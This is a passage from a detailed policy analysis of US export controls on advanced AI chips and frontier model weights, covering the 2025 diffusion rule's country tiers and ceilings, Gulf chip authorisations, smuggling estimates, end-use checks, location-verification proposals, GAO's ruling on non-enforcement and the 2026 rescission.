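| November 2025 | Commerce Department authorisation for G42 and Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which press reports took as a figure for each company |
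| November 2025 | Humain's plan with Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years |

Only the Microsoft, G42 and Humain authorisations permit shipments. They are much smaller than the plans, but 35,000 GB300s would be enough for a frontier run. If each counts as one B300, with a TPP of 54,000, their aggregate TPP is 1.89 billion, equal to that of about 118,000 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

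The Commerce Department said in November 2025 that G42 and Humain had to meet strict security and reporting requirements and that BIS would monitor them. It did not publish the requirements. G42 has described its internal compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which is meant to keep American technology secure, but that description does not show what its licence requires.

US agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia add political commitments. In May 2025, the White House said the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones, protect US technology against diversion, and fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus. In November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence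 Partnership. The White House said it would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting those systems from foreign influence.

Reports from October 2025 suggested that Washington had linked Emirati chip approvals to Emirati investment in the United States. The first approvals reportedly favoured American operators, while G42 had to wait. This suggests that BIS can use licences to decide who runs a site as well as how many chips it receives.

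ECRA treats information in licence applications as confidential unless the government decides that releasing it serves the national interest, so outsiders cannot see the conditions of G42's and Humain's licences, the number of chips delivered under them, or how often the companies must report. The quantities in the table date from 2025, and an Emirati company that has since joined the approved list may be able to buy more without a new licence.

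### Conditions on training

The public commitments for G42's and Humain's chips cover security, who operates the chips, who may use them and how much the Gulf states invest in return. No published condition limits what either company may train, or requires it to tell BIS before a large training run, test a model for dangerous abilities or stop training at a given size.

Rules on who may use the chips affect training indirectly. A licence condition can stop a Chinese developer from renting a cluster to train a model, but the same cluster could train an equally capable model for an Emirati, French or American developer without breaching that condition.

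BIS has broad power to attach conditions to licences, so it could probably go further and require advance notice of any training run above 10^26 operations. A buyer that badly wants chips has a strong reason to accept. The condition would also oblige a foreign developer to report its training to the federal government, which otherwise has no such requirement.

There are several reasons to doubt that this would amount to a general system, however:

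- It would bind only companies that need a licence. A developer in India or France could train without any such duty, and so might an approved Emirati company, depending on the terms of its approval.
- It would cover only chips that arrive under the new terms. BIS would have to find another way to bind chips that an operator already owns.
- A developer that rents the chips may not be a party to the licence. The operator would have to pass the duty on in its rental contracts.
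- BIS's staff know export control. Judging whether a model is dangerous requires different expertise.

A company could also challenge a condition that has little to do with controlling the exported item. The bigger obstacle to such conditions may be commercial, since the administration wants Gulf states to build on American chips, and strict terms would make other suppliers more attractive.

### How many chips go astray

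Conditions on custody matter only if chips stay where they are licensed to be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median of 660,000, given earlier, covers several years and adjusts for each chip's power, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both estimates have wide ranges because researchers have to infer smuggling from indirect evidence.

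Even the low end of Epoch's range is large compared with the Gulf authorisations. The median, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, is more than five times the computing power of 35,000 GB300s. At 30% of peak speed, about 43,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so 660,000 could in principle support about 15 such runs at once. But a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips in one well-connected cluster, and smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers. The estimate is therefore a better guide to China's total supply than to the number of frontier models trained on smuggled chips.

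Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, shows how hard it can be to tell diversion from rental. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products in roughly two years, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion.

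The Megaspeed case was still unsettled in November 2026. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote that the US government had reportedly wanted to add the company to a restricted list, and mentioned an alleged Chinese spy linked to it. These allegations are second-hand and deserve little weight until a court or agency presents evidence.

Moving a controlled chip from Malaysia to China without a licence is a clear violation. If the chip stays in Malaysia and a Chinese developer rents it, legality depends on BIS's rules about remote customers, which the agency changed only in November 2026.

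### End-use checks

BIS's traditional method of verification is the end-use check, a visit to the foreign company that has ordered or received an American item. A pre-licence check, made before BIS decides on an application, is meant to confirm that the buyer exists and has a credible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer looks for the delivered goods and asks how the company uses them.

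A check abroad depends on the host government's consent and the company's cooperation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* reports that, under a policy BIS set in October 2022, the United States may tighten restrictions on a company if its government prevents a check. After 60 days of delay, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which removes its access to licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving it to the Entity List.

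A visit is a fairly good way to count hardware. If an operator says it has 35,000 GB300s in racks of 72, an officer can look for about 486 racks and compare serial numbers with the supplier's records. But the officer cannot tell from the racks what they are computing. To learn whether a cluster has trained a frontier model, BIS would need the operator's job logs or customer records and someone able to interpret them.

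BIS also has few people for this work. In 2025, it had roughly 600 staff for all controlled items and about a dozen export control officers abroad. CNAS found that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency carries out more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, but these are for machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals as well as chips. The administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from about $191 million to $303 million for fiscal year 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million.

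The November rule gives BIS more customers to assess by requiring licences for five more countries. Host governments could do some of this work. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips from its territory since July 2025, and its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power data would be especially useful for monitoring training, since the operator of a large cluster cannot hide its electricity use from the utility.

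### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want the chips themselves to do part of the checking. A common proposal uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The server measures the time until the reply arrives.
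4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than half that time multiplied by the speed of light.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Checking a chip's location this way therefore works best when there are trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

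Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would require location verification on advanced chips within six months of becoming law and require exporters to report credible signs of diversion to BIS. It appears not to have become law by November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

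The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. Nvidia has opposed mandatory hardware controls, arguing that hackers could exploit a remote "kill switch". Location reporting does not require a kill switch, however, and in December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The company also worries about losing sales. Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, and buyers elsewhere may hesitate to purchase hardware that reports to an American company.

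Supporters' best argument is the shortage of inspectors. A dozen officers cannot visit every data centre, but an automatic check could run on every chip each day and direct them to the few suspicious sites. BIS would still learn only where a chip is, so it could not tell from the check whether a Chinese or an American developer was renting a cluster in Johor.

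## The 2025 diffusion rule's approved data centres and their rescission

End-use checks and location signals show BIS where chips are after a supplier has shipped them. In January 2025, the agency tried to set in advance how much computing power could accumulate in each foreign country. Its diffusion rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), would have required exporters to get a licence to send the strongest AI chips to any destination. The rule relaxed this requirement depending on where the buyer was based, how many chips it wanted and how well it would protect them.

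BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule but abandoned it two days before the deadline. The rule is still the federal government's most direct attempt to decide where in the world developers may train frontier models.

### Why BIS wanted licences everywhere

The earlier controls rested on BIS's judgement that even a few advanced chips could help Chinese military or intelligence services. That reasoning justified blocking most sales to a small set of countries and left the rest of the world largely alone. By 2024 BIS was also worried about large clusters in other places. Its argument in the rule's preamble ran as follows:

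1. The amount of computing used in training is a reasonable guide to how capable a model will be.
2. Only a large cluster of advanced chips can train the most capable models.
3. Any such cluster abroad carries some risk of theft or diversion. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and a thief who obtains a model's weights can copy them anywhere at once.
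4. BIS should therefore steer the largest clusters to low-risk countries and attach security conditions to those built elsewhere.

The worldwide licence requirement covered chips in 3A090.a and computers in 4A090.a. The weaker chips in 3A090.b still needed a licence only for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS also added a separate control on the weights of the strongest closed models.

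### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Treatment of large chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, once they had signed a certification |
| Embargoed | Macau and the D:5 countries | BIS would normally refuse, as before |
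| Middle group | Every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and Brazil | BIS would normally approve up to a national ceiling and refuse above it |

BIS chose the partners because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests. The list was much shorter than the existing groups of friendly countries. India, for example, is in Country Group A:5 but was not a partner, and only ten of the European Union's 27 members were.

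Partner companies relied on a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The buyer and its ultimate parent both had to be based in partner countries, so a German data centre with an Emirati parent did not qualify. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the partner countries or use them for a prohibited purpose. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the new weight control. The supplier had to send the certification to BIS once the buyer's chips totalled 253 million TPP.

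The promise about renting went beyond the usual export rules because it covered developers who never took possession of a chip. Under it, an Emirati company could not have rented a Norwegian cluster for a frontier training run without BIS's permission.

### Ceilings and small orders

Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so the 253 million TPP above equals about 16,000 of either chip.

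Small orders had their own licence exception, Low Processing Performance. Each final owner outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Companies with a Macau or D:5 parent could not use the exception. The supplier had to ship directly to the owner, without a distributor, and send BIS a certificate from the owner that it was still under the limit. The supplier also had to report any shipments totalling more than 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) to BIS.

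A university or bank could run a sizeable AI service on 1,700 H100s. The same chips would be of little use to a frontier developer, because at 30% of peak speed they would take more than six years to perform 10^26 operations.

Larger orders from countries in the middle group needed a licence, and BIS capped each country at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Every application had to include a firm purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year. Both conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's cap that it might never use. Small orders under the licence exception did not count toward the cap.

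Washington could raise a government's ceiling by up to 100% in return for suitable security assurances. No government had qualified by July 2025, when the list in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, was still empty.

A training run of 10^26 operations was still possible under the national ceiling. A company that obtained a country's whole allowance of 50,000 H100s and put them in a single cluster could have completed one in about 78 days at 30% of peak speed. BIS was trying to keep the middle group behind the frontier, which it expected to keep advancing.

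### Approved data centres

A company that wanted more than a share of the national ceiling could ask BIS to approve it as a validated end user. BIS created this status in 2007 for civilian buyers in China, letting them receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it extended the status to data centres outside the D:5 countries. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes that change as a step towards the diffusion rule.

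The 2024 scheme had one kind of approval. The diffusion rule replaced it with two, universal and national.

Under either, the owner of the chips had to apply. If another company operated them, that company needed an authorisation too. BIS could also ask for written assurances from anyone else involved, such as the landlord or the firm guarding the building.

**Universal status** was for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a partner country. One approval covered sites anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, within these limits:

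- No more than 25% of the company's AI computing power could be outside the partner countries, which left at least 75% inside them.
- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside them.
- A company based in the United States had to keep at least half in the United States.

BIS measured these shares by the TPP of all 3A090.a chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) nevertheless called the national caps the rule's primary mechanism, because most companies in the middle group could not apply for universal status.

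**National status** was open to companies based almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS set a separate ceiling for each company in each country, and these chips did not count towards the national one:

| Period | Ceiling (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
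| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are cumulative totals. BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The ceiling for early 2026 should therefore match what BIS expected the leading developers to use in early 2025, about 120,000 H100s. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Its owner may not have used all of them for one run, but BIS seems to have underestimated how quickly the largest clusters would grow.

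### Security and reporting conditions

Approval depended on meeting security requirements at the site. Perkins Coie lists baseline protections for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and standards for screening staff. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Applicants also had to disclose business with government or military organisations in Macau and the D:5 countries. Several federal agencies would review each application.

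A universal holder had to notify BIS 180 days before sending the first chips to a new data centre, so that BIS could add the address to its public list. The holder could use its authorisation letter to keep buying while BIS updated the list. It was responsible for keeping its worldwide total within the 25%, 7% and 50% limits.

BIS would therefore have known where most large clusters in the middle group were, who owned them and how they were secured. However, the ceilings applied to installed chips, so an approved company could have used all of its chips for a single training run.

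### A US cloud firm plans a site in the Gulf

Suppose an American cloud company expects to own computing power equal to 1 million H100s worldwide, including at a site in Abu Dhabi due to open on 1 January 2026.

Without approved status, the company would have to compete with every other large buyer in the UAE for chips, because its orders for Abu Dhabi would count towards the national ceiling of 50,000 H100s. It would therefore apply for universal status. If an Emirati partner operated the servers, the partner would need its own authorisation.

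Once approved, the company could install:

- up to 70,000 H100s in the UAE (7%);
- up to 250,000 in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and the rest of the middle group combined (25%);
- no fewer than 500,000 in the United States (50%).

It would have to notify BIS of the Abu Dhabi site by early July 2025.

Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 70,000 H100s would draw about 105 MW, a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. To fill the whole gigawatt with H100s, the company would need about 9.5 million worldwide. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would make a gigawatt site even harder to fit under the limit, because BIS measured computing power rather than electricity.

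National status might have suited this company better, since its ceiling would have risen to 320,000 H100s in 2027. BIS made that status available to American companies too, but "with certain limitations".

The 70,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 56 days, so the company could train a model with that much compute in Abu Dhabi. But it would have far more chips at home and would most likely keep its largest training runs there.

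### Where developers could have trained frontier models

The rule would have heavily favoured partner countries. Large projects announced outside the United States, China and Europe total 23.6 GW. Of this, 16 GW is in the UAE, India, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, which were all in the middle group. The other 7.6 GW is in South Korea and Canada, partner countries where a Korean or Canadian company could have built without a ceiling.

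BIS's November 2025 authorisation for G42, if it covers 35,000 GB300s for that company alone, is about 2.4 times the diffusion rule's three-year ceiling for the whole UAE. But it is almost exactly what G42 could have held under the rule with national status in early 2026, so for a single Emirati company the rule and the bilateral deal might have led to similar numbers of chips. One difference is that BIS published the rule's conditions, whereas G42's licence conditions are confidential.

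The later preliminary US–UAE understanding mentioned up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, one year's maximum would be ten times the UAE's three-year ceiling.

The rule placed no ceiling on companies from partner countries in their own countries, so it would have done little to stop a French or Japanese developer from training any model it chose there. It also did not limit the number of national holders in one country, so several could each have reached the ceiling, although combining their clusters for one training run would have been difficult.

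### The case for the rule

The main argument was that BIS could not prevent diversion while chips went freely to countries next to the ones it was worried about. This argument gained support in November 2026, when the administration that had rejected the diffusion rule cited the same risk in requiring licences for chip exports to four Southeast Asian countries from the middle group.

A worldwide requirement would also have told BIS where large clusters were, including those that suppliers shipped straight from Taiwan.

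BIS also argued that if the largest clusters spread slowly, the government and developers could study each generation of models and work out protections before anyone trained its successor in a less secure place. This depends on the delay being long enough. BIS aimed for about a year, and the 2025 experience with Colossus suggests that the rule's ceilings might have fallen more than a year behind the frontier.

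Finally, BIS thought that a ceiling would encourage foreign data centres to adopt American security standards, because approved status was worth much more than a share of the national allowance. The ceiling would have had little effect on companies with ordinary needs. BIS also did not restrict access to finished models through applications and programming interfaces, so a country could use the most advanced AI without hosting the chips that trained it.

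### Objections

ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD argued the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. In 2025 this was a weak objection for large orders, because Huawei had few chips to export and a buyer who was denied 100,000 Nvidia chips had no comparable Chinese offer. The objection was more reasonable in the long term, because a government that cannot rely on American supply has a reason to invest in alternatives before good ones exist.

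Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Supporters could answer that Microsoft was eligible for universal status and, with that status, could have placed up to a quarter of its computing power in those countries, but that would not satisfy a government that wanted its own companies to own the infrastructure. BIS had also set ceilings only until 2027, while large data centres take years to plan and pay for.

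The European Commission objected that the rule gave some member states second-tier status, and argued that all of them should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. BIS could have replied that it could add countries to the partner list or double a country's ceiling in return for assurances. But it is hard to see how BIS's first test separated EU members so sharply, since all of them apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive goods. National enforcement varies, but the rule's preamble does not explain why each country was placed where it was.

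The rule would also have been hard to administer. BIS's small staff would have had to track national totals, review data-centre applications and monitor the worldwide shares of large companies. The exceptions would have spared them from reviewing most small orders, but the Trump administration's complaint that the system was burdensome still had some merit.

Much of the disagreement over the rule is about whether the United States gains more from having American chips used everywhere or from having the largest clusters in a few places. Critics and supporters both wanted American firms to lead, but they differed over how soon competitors could replace those firms and how much harm a leaked model or a diverted cluster could do.

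### Non-enforcement from May 2025

The Commerce Department wrote in a PDF dated 12 May 2025 that it had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, and on its website the next day that it had "announced" one. Either way, Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The department called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, it also complained that the rule stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries the rule treated as second-tier.

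BIS promised a replacement. Meanwhile, it kept the older licence requirements for most of the Middle East, for China and for companies anywhere that have a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also issued guidance on diversion, on Huawei's chips and on training models for Chinese firms.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still included the partner-country exception in August 2026. Pillsbury notes that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. A company that ignored the rule was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it, which a later administration could have withdrawn.

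BIS's drafting made matters worse. Before 2025, § 742.6 required a licence for 3A090.a chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. The diffusion rule replaced that sentence with the worldwide requirement and kept the old country list only for the weaker 3A090.b chips. If the amended text was read literally, a promise not to enforce the new requirement could have left no general licence requirement for an H200 going to Saudi Arabia. BIS treated the older controls as still in force, and guidance in 2026 confirmed this for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries, wherever they operated.

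The Commerce Department sent a first draft of a replacement rule to other agencies for review in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Under a version that Reuters saw, exports of 200,000 chips or more might have required investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 would have needed assurances from their governments. The draft had no tiers of countries, but it kept the idea of heavier conditions for larger clusters. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration.

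### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under the Act, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to disapprove it. The Commerce Department had not submitted the press release because it did not consider it a rule.

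GAO answered on 12 May 2026, in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It treated the two parts of the announcement separately:

1. The planned rescission was not yet a final action. The department still had to go through a rulemaking, so Congress had nothing to review.
2. The decision not to enforce was final. It came from a federal agency, applied to every company under the diffusion rule, looked to the future and changed policy. It therefore met the Act's definition of a rule.

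The department argued that the press release was only a first step, citing a court test for when a company may challenge an agency's decision. GAO replied that this test concerns access to the courts, whereas the Act concerns oversight by Congress. GAO also found no sign that the instruction to staff was provisional. BIS had not asked for comments on it or called it a draft.

The harder question was whether the Act's exception for internal agency procedure applied. Agencies routinely choose which violations to pursue, and GAO had earlier accepted that some of these choices need not go to Congress. In 2024, it found that the Department of Education could pause penalties for late student loan payments without submitting the decision to Congress, because borrowers still owed the money and the penalties would return. But GAO concluded that companies' duties under the diffusion rule had stopped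 altogether, so they no longer needed the licences, certifications or reports it prescribed. The Commerce Department had weakened its position by writing that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO's distinction makes sense, because a blanket promise never to apply a regulation gives companies almost the same freedom as repealing it. But its opinion had little practical effect. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and the licence requirement was not restored. The opinion allowed members of Congress to seek a resolution of disapproval, which the president could have vetoed. Even a successful resolution would have struck down only the blanket policy, leaving BIS to choose which violations to pursue.

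### What BIS removed and kept on 19 November 2026

The remote access rule formally ended the diffusion rule, which BIS wrote "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA). This also left GAO's finding with little practical importance, since BIS no longer had a regulation to decline to enforce.

Morrison Foerster describes the rescission as covering most of the 2025 rule. BIS removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a and 4A090.a items, together with the three groups of countries and their ceilings, which Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as giving way to controls by destination and end use;
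- the licence exceptions for partner countries and small orders;
- the control on model weights.

BIS kept:

- the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h);
- the licence exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips and servers, known as Advanced Compute Manufacturing;
- the older licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and for companies with a Macau or D:5 parent;
- the technical thresholds for controlled chips.

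BIS's manufacturing exception lets a private server factory in Malaysia, for example, receive thousands of accelerators for assembly without a licence, but the factory may not train an AI model on them.

The data-centre authorisation of October 2024 predates the diffusion rule and does not depend on it. Rescinding the rule should therefore return the authorisation to its original single form, without the 25%, 7% and 50% limits or the quarterly ceilings. An operator in Saudi Arabia or Malaysia could still find the authorisation useful, since it would otherwise need a licence for each order. An Indian data centre would have little reason to apply, so BIS would have no opportunity to set security conditions for it.

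## The 2025 control on model weights

The diffusion rule's ceilings and approved sites applied to chips, but a company that finishes training a model in Abu Dhabi can copy the weights to another country without moving any hardware. BIS therefore created a separate classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the strongest closed models and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. A companion provision, § 734.9(l), covered weights made abroad on controlled chips and was the only federal provision that would have applied to the result of an offshore training run, whoever the developer was.

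In the rule's preamble, BIS cited an assessment by US intelligence officials that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so anyone who obtains the weights can skip training, the stage that chip controls make difficult.

### Which models the control covered

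ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had set the same threshold for reporting training runs.

Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) explains that the count included both the main training run and later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), but not data collection or curation. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in later training would have reached 1.1 × 10^26, which was above the threshold.

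Models with published weights were exempt, because the EAR do not apply to software and technology that someone has made freely available to the public. This created a problem for closed models built on open ones. If every such model were exempt, a developer could start from a published model, add a great deal of secret training and avoid the control. The National Law Review describes BIS's solution. The new model was exempt unless its additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

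- 2.5 × 10^25 operations;
- 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

The percentage would have mattered only once an open model had passed 10^26 operations. If the best open model had used 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, a developer could have added up to 5 × 10^25 more in private.

### A threshold that moved with open models

BIS did not want to control closed models that were no better than ones anyone could download. A note to 4E091 therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. As open models improved, the threshold would rise above 10^26. The open model's developer could be from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong model.

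The note was harder to apply than a fixed number because it did not specify whose training efficiency counted. Suppose the best open model matches closed models that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but its developer trained it efficiently with only 5 × 10^25. The threshold stays at 10^26 if "needed" means what an efficient developer would use, but rises to 3 × 10^26 if it means what a typical closed developer would use.

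Companies could classify their own models using BIS's technical instructions or ask the agency to confirm that a model fell outside the control. According to the National Law Review, they could also rely on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

### How § 734.9(l) covered weights made abroad

Weights that a developer makes in the United States are subject to the EAR because of where they are, unless the developer publishes them. Weights made in Abu Dhabi needed another connection. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, contains the test that BIS wrote for them:

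1. Is the item covered by 4E091? An open model, or a closed one below the threshold, was outside the rule.
2. Did a plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produce the weights? For this purpose the data centre is the plant. Chips and servers count as its major components, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*.
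3. Is the plant or component itself subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced chips and computers, including 3A090 and 4A090? It did not matter whether the chip came from Arizona or Taiwan.
4. Where are the weights going? Any destination in the world met this test.

If the weights passed all four tests, they were subject to the EAR. The developer's nationality appears nowhere in the list.

Section 734.9(l) therefore built on the chip rule, § 734.9(h). If BIS had not extended that rule worldwide at the same time, § 734.9(l) might not have covered a model trained in France on accelerators shipped from Taiwan.

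BIS specified that foreign-made 4E091 weights included weights that had been further trained, fine-tuned or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory), so modifying a model did not remove it from the rule.

Section 734.9(l) made the finished weights subject to the EAR but did not restrict training itself. The licence requirement applied when someone exported, reexported or transferred the weights. A developer that kept its weights on the cluster where it had trained them had no obligations under this provision.

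### The licence requirement and the allied exception

Sending 4E091 weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the rule's partner countries, so companies from India and the UAE faced the same presumption as Chinese ones.

The AIA licence exception removed the requirement for weights sent to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a partner country, regardless of who had trained them. The recipient could be anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as it stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions.

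Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export or reexport to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. This rule could have forced developers to seek licences for many of their own engineers. BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies from partner countries. An Emirati developer did not qualify for this exemption, so it could have needed a licence to give an Indian or Egyptian engineer access to the weights of its own model.

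### Security conditions on storage

BIS took the storage conditions from three paragraphs of the rule's guidelines for approved data centres, but applied them to any facility that relied on the exception for weights. In outline:

- **Protection of the site.** The operator had to meet the security standard that the federal government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with an accredited outside assessor certifying this each year. It also had to guard against tampering and the seizure of chips, keep windows out of the server rooms, and have either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
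- **Protection of the weights.** The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection from which someone might extract them.
- **Vetting of staff.** Anyone with unescorted access needed a background check. The operator had to exclude people with a history of working for governments, militaries or intelligence services in Macau or the D:5 countries, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

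The limit on outgoing data is about 64 kilobytes per second for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Such a model takes up one terabyte, and a thief could extract it in six months at that steady rate, which is no faster than a slow internet connection. If a connection allowed the weights to leave within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

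### An American developer with a model in Abu Dhabi

The American cloud company in the earlier example could have installed enough H100s in Abu Dhabi for a run of 10^26 operations, but as an approved company it would have needed BIS's permission for that run. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025) lists the conditions of approved status, which included a ban on training 4E091 models outside the partner countries without authorisation. Fine-tuning a covered model was allowed if it took no more than 25% of the original training operations.

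Suppose BIS agrees, and the company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations that is better than any published one. Its later obligations would have depended on where it sent the weights and who received them:

| Destination of the weights | What the company would have owed |
|---|---|
| Its own servers in California | No licence, because bringing an item into the United States is not a reexport |
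| Its Irish subsidiary's servers in Dublin | No licence, but secure storage |
| Its own site in India | No licence, but secure storage |
| An Indian customer's servers in India | A licence, which BIS would normally have refused |
| Its own office in China | A licence |

The company could still have sold access to the model in India through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests without receiving the weights. BIS wrote that it would prohibit API access abroad only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

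The control would therefore have required little of this company beyond security measures, many of which it might have wanted anyway. The company's main constraint was needing BIS's permission to train in Abu Dhabi at all.

### An Emirati developer using American chips

If an Emirati company had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, its legal position would have depended first on how it obtained the chips.

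An Emirati company with 35,000 GB300s would have exceeded the UAE's national ceiling and needed approved status of its own. It would then have needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model in the UAE. Approved companies could store the weights of such models only in partner countries, or in facilities elsewhere that a company from a partner country owned or operated. The Emirati company's own building in Abu Dhabi met neither condition, so the company would have needed a further concession from BIS to keep the model there.

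A smaller company could have bought chips under ordinary licences, and the UAE's whole allowance would have been enough for the run. The approved-site conditions would not have applied, and unless its chip licences contained a similar term, it could have trained the model and kept it in Abu Dhabi without asking BIS. After that:

- Selling access through an API would have required no licence.
- Copying the weights to its own office in Paris would have required one, and BIS would normally have refused it, because the office's parent was Emirati.
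- Giving them to another Emirati company would have been a transfer (in-country) and would also have met a presumption of denial.
- Sending them to a French company in Paris would have required no licence, provided that the French company stored them securely.
- Publishing them would have required no licence and no security.

Because BIS left published weights uncontrolled, the Emirati developer could have published its model for everyone in the world but could not have shared it privately with its own staff in France. This gave foreign developers a reason to publish models that they might otherwise have kept closed, which was the wrong incentive for models with dangerous abilities.

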